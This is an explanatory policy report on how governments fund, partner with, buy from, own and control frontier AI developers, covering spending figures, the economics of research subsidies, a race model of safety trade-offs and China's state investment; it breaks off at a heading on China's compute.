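# Government involvement in frontier AI development: funding, partnership, procurement and state control

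## Who builds frontier AI and how governments take part

Private companies train nearly all frontier AI models, the most capable models available. Governments fund research, lend computing power, sign contracts with AI companies and take shares in technology companies. They can also direct what developers do. In one case in the United States in 2026, officials restricted access to a model that its developer considered ready for release.

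### What a frontier model takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a series of steps on a computer, whereas earlier systems did one job each. This year's frontier model will probably be ordinary in two years, so a law or contract that uses the term needs to include a date or a measurable threshold.

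A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. To train a model, developers first run huge quantities of text, code and images through it and adjust the weights until it predicts the material well. They then adjust the weights again, using human judgements and tasks with checkable answers. Anyone with a copy of the resulting file and enough hardware can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability because weights can travel around the world within hours.

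Training takes chips, electricity, data and specialist staff. The largest expense is compute, which means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, or the processing they supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google's breakdown of its technical infrastructure spending for the third quarter of 2026: about 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Most of the spending therefore goes on equipment that needs replacing about every six years, and that equipment falls behind even sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a cluster of fixed size falls in three years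 to about a thirty-sixth of its starting position relative to the rest. A government that buys a supercomputer once and does not keep investing will therefore not stay near the frontier for long.

Even well-funded developers face limits on chips, power and staff. Almost all of the chips come from a single foundry in Taiwan, and grid connections take years. Google reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, after signing multi-year agreements for capacity, leases and energy. Staff may be the hardest input for a state to command, since researchers can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this argument about China, where a laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best people after a state takeover, even with privileged access to state compute.

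These costs explain why so few organisations train frontier models. The spending comes years before the revenue, and the companies that can bear it mostly have large profitable businesses or investors willing to wait. The spending strains even these companies. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the twelve months to September 2026. That is 70% less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, depend heavily on cloud companies for compute, so part of what the four spend serves them.

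Industry now produces over 90% of notable models, by Stanford HAI's count. The developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A government that has no involvement in AI development will therefore know little about what these companies are building.

### Private and public spending

The gap between private and public money is very wide, though its size depends on what is counted. The four largest private spenders expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's compilation of company forecasts. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend another $88.1 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

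The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) sets out the White House's request for AI research across federal agencies. GovExec (2026), a news outlet covering the US civil service, reports the Energy Department's AI request. By far the largest government request is the Pentagon's $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration has also called the Pentagon, or US Defense Department, the Department of War since September 2025. US fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

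| Spender and purpose | Amount | Period and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all capital spending | $720–740bn | 2026, company forecasts of October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| SpaceX, capital spending | $88.1bn | 2026, company plan | Finance.ua |
| US agencies, AI grants and contracts | about $5.9bn | 2024, money committed | Stanford HAI |
| US agencies, AI research and development | $2.8bn | Fiscal 2026, request | National Science and Technology Council |
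| US Energy Department, AI | $1.2bn | Fiscal 2027, request | GovExec |
| Pentagon, government-owned AI infrastructure | $46bn | Multi-year, fiscal 2027 request | MeriTalk |
| European governments, AI contracts | about $1.25bn | 2024, mostly contract ceilings | Stanford HAI |

The four companies' capital spending totals about $2 billion a day. Their annual total is some 260 times the whole federal request for AI research in fiscal 2026, and about 125 times the broader 2024 count of federal grants and contracts.

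Both ratios compare different kinds of spending, since capital spending goes to buildings and machines while research budgets go mostly to staff. Some of the private money is also not for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Much of the new capacity will be used to run models for customers, not to train them. Even if only a tenth of the total went to frontier training, it would exceed every annual public figure in the table and the multi-year Pentagon request.

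Public funding figures can refer to money requested, appropriated or paid, and these amounts may differ. In mid-October 2026 the US government was running on stopgap funding. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that Congress had passed neither the final 2027 spending bills nor the special budget bill on which the Pentagon's $46 billion depends. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes that money in a $102.5 billion line for new technology and autonomy. Accounts of the amount also differ. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027, while MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort, so the smaller sum may be part of the larger.

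The totals also depend on how AI spending is defined. Stanford HAI counts $5.1 billion of federal AI grants in 2024, more than twice the $2.24 billion that the National Science and Technology Council lists for AI research that year. Stanford includes awards in which AI is one of several activities, while the Council relies on agencies' own classification. By the Council's narrower measure, the administration requested $1.83 billion for 2026, down from an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. Two months after the Council's document appeared, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, while its senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

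China's spending does not fit the table. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment vehicles, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, but the amount surely varied from year to year, and the funds may recover their investments, so the total is not equivalent to budget outlays.

The gap is so large that most governments cannot match the companies and would gain little from trying. It is more useful to compare the cost of public funding with its effects, and how they compare depends on the form the funding takes.

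### Seven forms of involvement

Governments take part in seven main ways, ranging from grants, which transfer the fewest of a developer's decisions to the state, to a centralised project, which transfers the most. Ranking them by cost would give a different order, since a rule on when companies may release a model costs the government almost nothing.

A grant is public money for a stated research purpose. The recipient does not repay it or deliver a product in exchange. The state gets new knowledge and trained researchers. Officials choose the projects, and the researchers decide how to do the work. According to Stanford HAI, US agencies made 22,364 AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024. The median was $304,000, which pays for a small team but is far less than a frontier training run costs.

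Governments can provide public compute, which is processing time on machines they own or rent, and in return they get research that the users could not otherwise have afforded. An allocation committee decides who gets time, but users choose what to run. By 2025, China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41, though private owners still held most of the world's large-scale capacity.

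A public-private partnership is an agreement under which a government and private bodies share the cost, work and results of a project. The state typically contributes laboratories, data and scientific staff, and the agreement sets out who decides what. One current example is the Genesis Mission, a US programme for AI in science led by the Energy Department. American agencies sometimes use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most standard procurement and grant rules, so the parties negotiate its terms. Stanford HAI found only 185 of these agreements for AI over twelve years, but their median value was close to $1 million.

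Through procurement, a government buys working products and services for its own use. The government decides what to buy, but the contract determines how it may use them. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over permitted uses in early 2026.

An equity stake is part-ownership of a company through shares, with or without voting rights. The state provides cash, compute or other support in return for a claim on future profits, and its influence over the company's decisions depends on its votes and board seats. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and that India could take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

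Control of release gives the state influence over when a model comes out and who may use it. In return, the state may offer only security testing and classified threat information. Under a compulsory version, officials would make the final decision. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version, in which developers can give the government 30 days of access before release and need no licence.

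A centralised project is a single state-led effort that absorbs or replaces a country's competing frontier developers. The state provides the money, compute and security, receives the model, and makes the main decisions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a state could create such a project by nationalising domestic developers, starting a separate government project or forming a partnership. It adds that a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere. That would make it one of the most extensive forms of government involvement, because the state would also decide what everyone outside the project may not build.

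Governments do not have to move through these forms of involvement in order, and they often use several at once with the same company. Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at the same time unless it keeps those roles in separate institutions.

### Ownership and control

A state can own a frontier AI company without controlling it, or control it without owning it. Ownership is a claim on the company's assets and profits, while control is the power to make its decisions. For frontier AI, the most important decisions are what to train, who holds the weights, who may use the model, and when to release it.

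A government's ownership stake in an AI developer can be separate from its power over the company. If a government holds 5% of a developer in non-voting shares, it collects 5% of any dividend, but the shares give it no say in decisions. If it instead owns no shares but can legally delay any release by 90 days, it receives no dividends, but its officials can hold up every product launch.

Kalash favours the first arrangement. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended and no power over what models produce, and citizens would share in the gains. He also notes that ownership could reduce public control, because a state that profits from a company may be less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up.

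Governments have long controlled the strategic uses of some technologies without owning the underlying science. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites nuclear technology, where no private actor may build weapons, and space launch, where private companies fly under government licences with the state as their main early customer. The comparison shows fairly well what governments want from AI, but it is less useful for predicting what they can achieve, since a licence does little once someone has copied a model's weights abroad.

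The Pentagon's infrastructure request falls between the two. The state would own hardened data centres and the chips inside them, while companies would still own the commercial models the military is adopting. Owning the hardware lets officials decide where a model runs and who can access it, but it doesn't let them change what the developer trained the model to do or make the developer supply the next version.

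Nationalisation can be hard or soft. Hard nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to state ownership. Soft nationalisation gives the state control over what a company does, through rules, contracts and pressure, while the company stays privately owned. A centralised project is different from both, since a state could take over one developer and leave its rivals competing, or centralise development without buying any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the second possibility for the United States, where the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Using this power to centralise AI development could have much the same effect as taking the companies over.

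Writers disagree about how far nationalisation has gone, largely because they define it differently. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that it has already begun. Almost any industrial policy would meet so broad a definition. The Cairo Review looks at decision rights and finds the United States far from formal takeover but already some way into soft nationalisation. It expects pressure to build in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on release, then classified work and priority access to hardware. It considers seizure likely only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes.

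A 2023 US order that required developers to share safety-test results with the government was revoked when the administration changed in January 2025, and compliance with its 2026 successor is voluntary. But company executives reportedly now regard early government access as expected, whatever the order says. If so, officials have gained influence that no statute gives them and no court has tested. The Chinese state starts with more leverage, through model registration, compute allocation and partnerships with state-owned firms, so it has less need to own the developers.

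### The decisions in order

A government considering any of this first has to ask whether public action would achieve something companies would not do anyway. It then has to judge how much rival states' plans should change the answer, given that those plans are often uncertain and sometimes exaggerated.

If there is a case for acting, the government's choice of instrument depends on what is missing. Grants can fund missing knowledge, and public compute can help researchers who lack machines. A partnership suits problems that need both public laboratories and private models. An agency that needs a working tool should buy one, on terms that differ for civilian and military use. A government needs a stake to have a claim on the profits, and some control of release to have a say over dangerous capabilities. For each instrument, the parties must also agree on who owns the results, what the buyer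 may do with the product, and how either side can leave.

The last decision, whether the state should run frontier development itself, is the hardest to reverse. A further question is whether earlier state-run technology programmes give any reason to think the state would do it well.

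## Deciding whether public action is justified

The usual economic case for public support of research rests on spillovers, which are benefits or harms that fall on people other than those who pay for the work. A company weighs a project's cost against what it expects to earn, so it may turn down a project that would be well worth its cost to society if most of the benefit goes to other people. This argument is harder to apply to frontier AI because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

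### Why companies do too little research

The American economist Richard Nelson made the argument for basic research in a 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Basic research makes later inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones. A company that pays for a discovery in chemistry may find that it is most useful to a firm in another industry. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson still held that the range of resulting inventions is unpredictable and often large, and that the findings should therefore be in the public domain. He corrected his earlier account by noting that companies have managed to patent some basic results, which causes problems of its own.

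Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to research in general. Research is risky, and inventors cannot insure against failure, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. The results are hard to own, and because they cost almost nothing to reuse, any price that rewards the inventor will shut out some people who could have used them.

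Arrow gives the example of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does the next inventor, who then tests related metals. No workable patent system would let the discoverer charge them all. Selling the finding directly is also difficult, because a buyer cannot judge its value without seeing it and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. These problems are worst for basic research, because its results are useful only for further research.

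The point about risk applies less to large companies. Arrow noted that a corporation can insure itself by running many projects that are each small compared with its income. Google and Microsoft can do this with most AI research, but not with data-centre programmes that use much of their cash.

None of this settles what a government should do. *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?* (Karlson, Sandström and Wennberg, 2021) points out that Arrow's theory supports removing barriers to new companies as much as it supports subsidies.

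### How large the social return is

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, treat the whole US economy as one research project. They imagine that the country stops all research and development for a year and then resumes where it left off. It saves a year's research spending, but every later advance arrives a year late, so people are poorer in each future year by one year's growth. The benefit per dollar of research is then:

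(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed), and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States, Jones and Summers use 1.8% for g, 5% for r and 2.7% for x ÷ y. A permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 0.36 of a year's income today. Dividing that by 0.027 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research yields $13.30 in benefits on average.

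Taking the whole economy at once has two advantages. The costs include failed projects, and sales that one company merely takes from another cancel out. The main weakness is the assumption that research spending causes all growth in income per person. Jones and Summers therefore change their assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 |
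| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net private investment in buildings and equipment counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All the extra capital that growth requires counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year, and so understate growth | $21.50 |

The estimate depends most on how capital is treated. If a new chip design is useful only once someone has built a factory to make it, the factory is part of the cost. Likewise, new data centres are part of the cost of AI research that depends on them. Jones and Summers settle on a conservative figure of about $5 in benefits per dollar spent, and find it hard to get below $4. If half of all growth came from sources other than spending on innovation, such as workers' experience, these figures would halve, but benefits would still be well above costs.

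A government deciding whether to spend another billion dollars needs to know the return on that billion, which may be lower than the average return. Jones and Summers estimate that each extra dollar returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much past discoveries make new ones easier. At the bottom of that range, doubling research effort would produce only 17% more innovation.

These figures cover public and private research of every kind, so a government cannot use them to estimate the return on a particular AI programme. A high social return also does not justify a subsidy by itself. If companies expect to earn enough to do the research anyway, the public gets the spillovers without paying for them.

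### When a subsidy changes the decision

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public support. In a hypothetical case, a company could spend $100 million developing a tool that detects attempts to steal model weights, and would earn $80 million from it. Other developers would copy the method, bringing the total benefit to society, including the company's earnings, to $250 million. The company would lose $20 million, so it would not develop the tool without public support, even though doing so would leave society $150 million better off.

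The company would break even with a grant of $20 million, so a slightly larger grant would change its decision. A grant of $50 million would buy the same tool, and about $30 million of it would go to the company's shareholders with no additional benefit to the public.

Now suppose the company expects to earn $110 million. It will go ahead without help, so a $20 million grant would not affect its decision. The tool still works and society still benefits, so a programme that counts completed projects would record a success, even though the grant's additionality is zero.

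Officials often cannot tell these two companies apart, because only the applicant knows what it expects to earn, and it has a reason to understate the figure. If ten companies apply and only six need the money, paying all ten $20 million each costs $200 million, or about $33 million for each project that needed the funding to go ahead. The $80 million paid to the other four could have made four more projects possible, worth $600 million to society after costs.

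Large spillovers can make up for a lot of waste. The six extra projects produce a net benefit of $900 million, so the programme is still worthwhile. If the total benefit of each project were $105 million, their combined net benefit would be only $30 million. If each dollar of tax also cost the economy an extra 20 cents, raising the $200 million would do $40 million of damage. That exceeds the $30 million benefit, so the government would do better not to fund the programme.

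Public money may be replacing a company's own spending if the company announced the project before it applied for support, or if its own research budget falls after the grant arrives. Officials can ask what the company would cut without support and compare the answer with its earlier plans.

### What private money leaves out

The case for subsidizing commercial model development is weak. Another $1 billion of public money would add only about a seventh of one per cent to what the four largest private spenders plan to invest in 2026. Users probably gain more from AI than they pay for it, but companies are supplying it anyway. Some spillovers are also negative. Jones and Summers note that a company can profit by taking business from rivals, and that research teams can duplicate each other's work. Several developers training similar models at the same time are doing some of both, though their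 rivalry also lowers prices.

Safety research is more likely to need support. A method for checking whether a model behaves as intended does the most good when every developer uses it, but a company that publishes the method cannot charge its rivals for using it. Companies do fund some of this work, since customers avoid unreliable products. They probably underfund it most where customers would not notice the improvement, or where the findings might delay a release.

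Developers also have less reason to invest in security than society does. A developer has good reason to protect its model weights from competitors and needs no public money to do so. But if thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power companies, most of the damage would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Defence against a well-funded foreign intelligence service may therefore need a subsidy or a legal requirement.

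Academic researchers publish results that anyone can use, so they can't raise money against future sales. They also need information about the most important models, and leading developers disclose so little that an outside researcher with plenty of computing time may still be unable to study them.

Some public-interest uses of AI, such as translation for speakers of a small language, could benefit many people but have few paying customers. Where a large company would build the product anyway for its main markets, public money should pay only for adapting it to these uses.

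### Reasons beyond underinvestment

Catastrophic risk is a spillover too, but a subsidy to develop models faster could increase it. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, and the developer could lose no more than its own value. The developer therefore has less reason to be cautious than society does. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that good intentions can make developers cautious enough. They argue that both companies' founders set out to avoid the harms of unrestrained corporate development and then gave in to the same market incentives. They want publicly controlled models, but their argument supports rules on releasing models at least as well, since rules can also bind developers the government does not own.

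Dependence on a few suppliers becomes dangerous when a supplier or its government can cut off the service. The New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide after the US government placed export controls on it. It adds that Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British cloud market, and that the competition regulator puts the cost of restrictive licensing at £500 million a year or more. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, finds the same concentration in leading models and the infrastructure beneath them. A country that builds its own model but runs it on a foreign cloud still partly depends on foreign suppliers.

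Market concentration can also slow invention. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because some of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist already earns. Competition law addresses this problem more directly than a subsidy, which might strengthen the dominant company.

Public legitimacy depends on who gets a say. The Nation (2026) asks whether the public will have any influence over how a handful of companies change work and public debate. It also criticizes the US government for taking a 10% stake in Intel with little or no public discussion. State ownership can therefore leave the public with no more say than before.

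The public may also want a share in the gains from AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the 5% stake the company has proposed for the US government would let Americans share in AI's success. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that OpenAI may be trying to make friends in government. Both motives may be at work. A tax would reach companies that offer no shares, without making the state a part-owner of a business it regulates.

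### The entrepreneurial state

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks governments should aim to do more than correct market failures. In *The Entrepreneurial State*, Mazzucato (2011) argued that governments have created whole markets by paying for research before anyone could calculate the odds of success, and that private investors arrived once the state had absorbed the worst of the uncertainty. She cites a finding that 77 of 88 leading US innovations between 1971 and 2006 depended fully on federal support, and points out that a public grant funded the algorithm behind Google's search engine.

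Mazzucato concludes that the public should share in the rewards as well as the risks. An excerpt in Fortune (2026) from her latest book compares US government loans to the carmaker Tesla and the solar manufacturer Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt while Tesla succeeded, but Tesla's loan agreement gave the government shares only if the company failed. Mazzucato would have reversed that condition, so that gains on Tesla could cover losses on Solyndra. The reasoning is sound for a public investor with many projects, though it is easier to identify the best stake in hindsight than when the loan is made.

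Mazzucato has since applied the argument to AI in an article for PubAffairs Bruxelles, which calls on governments to shape the market from the start instead of relying on regulation and taxes later. She told Dugmore (2026), in *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, that the Trump administration's stake in Intel borrows "bits of The Entrepreneurial State" but leaves out the sharing of rewards with citizens.

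In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, Alberto Mingardi (2015), who directs a free-market institute in Milan, accuses Mazzucato of mistaking lucky by-products of government spending for successful plans. The US military paid for the network that became the internet, but it was buying defence research and did not foresee the commercial internet. Mingardi argues that some public money was bound to go to work connected with important inventions, because government spending in Western democracies grew from about 10% of national income to more than 40% during the 20th century. Private companies built the first railways, and Britain industrialised with little public research. He also objects that Mazzucato does not calculate what else the same money could have achieved.

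Mingardi also disputes some of her examples. One is a 1983 US law that offers tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales to companies that develop drugs for conditions with fewer than 200,000 patients. He calls this an ordinary correction of a market failure. He is right, but the law is still a useful model for AI products with few paying customers.

In a profile by the IMF (2020), Mazzucato denies that she favours central planning and points to GPS, the satellite navigation system on which Uber depends. The US government spent billions on it long before any taxi company could use it. This is good evidence that governments can pay for technology with distant and uncertain benefits, but it does not show that officials foresaw those benefits, which was Mingardi's point.

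Yet his criticism does not refute Nelson's and Arrow's argument. If public research produced the internet by accident, its unplanned spillovers were enormous, which is a reason to fund a wide range of research but much less of a reason to back a particular AI company. Mazzucato herself opposed some subsidies because they lacked additionality. In 2011 she recommended against enterprise zones, areas with tax or regulatory advantages, because any innovation in them would have taken place elsewhere anyway.

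### How government action fails

Officials usually know less than the companies they fund. Arthur Diamond, an economist quoted in the IMF profile, argues that officials are too far from the work to follow hunches. Private investors also struggle to predict which companies will succeed. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm whose partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. But investors who lose their own money have a stronger reason to stop funding a failing project than officials, who can keep funding it with other people's money.

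Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a related problem in a comment on Arrow's chapter. Before the Second World War, US aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the military tested them before awarding a production contract. Later, when developing an aircraft could cost $2 billion, the Air Force chose between drawings instead of prototypes. Companies promised too much, and the winner faced no further competition. A government that chooses an AI developer based on its plans runs the same risks, which it can reduce by paying in stages and keeping a second supplier.

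Companies can also capture a programme, so that it serves them instead of the public. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airline routes and fares. Its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, found the board so committed to protecting existing airlines that he helped abolish it. Grants attract a different kind of capture, by what Karlson and colleagues call "subsidy entrepreneurs", unproductive firms that become good at winning public money. Repeat awards to companies with few sales are a sign of this.

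Crowding out occurs when public money replaces private money. Karlson and colleagues report mixed evidence on how often this happens with business support. In frontier AI, a large public project could also slow work elsewhere by bidding up the price of scarce chips, grid connections and researchers. The project would then add less overall than its budget suggests.

Politics affects decisions even when officials have good information. R Street reports that the Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar rights over an AI developer could press it to change what its models tell people about politics. R Street concludes that governments should avoid even small stakes in companies and rely on broad taxes and general rules. This objection is strongest against ownership and case-by-case licensing,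 and much weaker against research grants spread across many universities, which give officials little influence over commercial models.

### Matching the reason to the instrument

A proposal is easier to judge once officials have stated the reason for it and looked for evidence that the reason applies. Several reasons may apply at once, but each needs its own evidence.

| Reason | Evidence to look for | Instruments that fit |
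|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nobody will fund the work, and the results will be public | Research grants |
| Researchers lack machines | Specific projects have stalled for want of computing time | Public compute |
| A useful product has few paying customers | A public body has agreed to use it | Procurement or a partnership |
| Outsiders bear the risk | The developer would pay only a small part of the damage | Testing, liability and control of release |
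| Dependence on a few suppliers | Switching is costly, or a foreign government could cut off supply | Competition law, purchasing terms, domestic capacity |
| Lack of public say | Important decisions bypass elected bodies | Legislation and open hearings |
| A share in the gains | Public support added value that ordinary taxes will miss | A better tax, or an equity stake |

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund shows that a policy's design can fail to serve its stated purpose. The government launched the fund in April 2026 with £500 million for British start-ups, partly to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. Freedom of information responses reported in the New Statesman showed that American owners held more than a third of the companies it backed. The government had attached no conditions to stop any of the companies from moving abroad or selling to a large US technology company. The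 fund may still make money, but its terms do not keep the technology in Britain. Requiring companies to repay the money if they left, or securing a public right to keep using their technology after a sale, would have served the stated aim better.

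## Weighing what rival states are doing

Governments often defend public support for frontier AI by pointing to another country's programme. A close rival can strengthen the case for acting, because companies don't account for the harm to their country if it falls behind. It can also make acting more dangerous, because developers in a hurry skip safety work and rival governments respond to the actions they see. Officials therefore need to judge how close the rival is and how it will react.

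### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.75 therefore means a 25% chance of disaster.

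In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 1.5, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, then each has reason to cut safety. Starting from complete safety on both sides, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. The added risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005, because the team wins half the time and faces an extra 1% risk of disaster when it does. A win is worth less as safety falls, so the teams stop gaining from further cuts at a safety level of 0.75, where the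 gain is 0.0067 × 0.75, or 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 25%. With n teams and enmity e, the safety level is µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that figure. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 1, so the average risk is 50%. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead over the other team, again up to 1. Leads are often small, and the risk comes to 52%. The formulas give these risks for other cases, with µ still at 1.5:

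| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Information raises the risk, but mostly because teams learn their own strength. Once they know that, learning about a rival adds only two points at full enmity and slightly reduces the risk when enmity is 0.5. Developers today know their own capabilities fairly well, so under this model governments have little reason to stay ignorant about rivals.

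The model gives governments a better reason to avoid misjudging their rivals. Its teams never misjudge each other, but under its rule for a leader, a team that is 0.8 ahead and believes it is only 0.2 ahead would run an 80% risk instead of 20%.

These results depend on the model's assumption that one winner takes everything, whereas real developers release similar AI models within months of each other. The model also assumes that safety work always slows development, though customers pay for reliability too. The results are sensitive to µ, the importance of skill. Doubling it to 3 cuts the risk for two teams that know their own capability from 50% to 15%. Capabilities are also fixed, so no government can spend money to improve its team and no rival can respond. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show what governments might change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest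 building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

### How China funds and steers its companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, and the state influences them through investment, infrastructure and rules. Much of the investment comes from government guidance funds, which national and local authorities run somewhat like venture capital firms. City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds* puts government venture funds across all industries at $912 billion over a decade. Stanford HAI's figure for AI companies alone is $184 billion over a longer period, so most of the money probably went to other industries.

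*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares these funds with private venture capital in Chinese AI. It examines where each kind of fund invested, how promising the companies appeared beforehand and how fast they grew afterwards. One sign of promise was how much software a company had already produced.

Government funds in China spread their money more widely than private funds did, including to poorer regions that private investors tend to avoid. They chose companies with weaker records, yet those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private money also tended to follow public money. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, reports that 71% of the AI companies that received both kinds of investment got government money first. The pattern was clearest when a company's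 hometown government invested directly in a firm with a weak record.

Beraja and colleagues think that local officials may know things about local companies that distant investors do not, so those investors can learn from where the government invests. That is plausible, but the study compares investments that officials chose, so it cannot show what the same companies would have done without them. A company that starts with little software can grow quickly from a low base. Private investors may also follow the state because its backing brings contracts and political protection, whatever the company's quality. Stanford SCCEI notes that it is still unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost. A government elsewhere could learn from the use of local knowledge, but it could not get a rate of return from the study.

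China's record of state investment in chips is a warning. The country registered its third national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an unsigned reference site. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* acknowledges that corruption and waste were widespread in the chip funds that preceded the national AI fund, but argues that critics who cite these problems overlook a newer strategy. Under this strategy, which it calls "platform state capitalism", the state manages a large field of innovators.

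China's "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI throughout industry, services, government and science. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that oversees the country's central state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in compute and support AI Plus projects. The current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, model evaluation and a national system for monitoring and distributing computing capacity. Private companies can therefore depend on the state for computing power and customers while remaining privately owned.

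The state also decides where much of the compute goes. Its "East Data, West Computing" project builds data centres inland, where land and power are cheap. Data centres that choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. This guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers, but AI developers have to work with slower hardware.

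The Cairo Review argues that the main danger for China is too much state direction of AI development. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and official plans stress pay, access to compute and researchers' freedom to change jobs. These are reasonable concerns for a government that can't order companies to invent, even though it can order them to cooperate.

### How far China's compute trails

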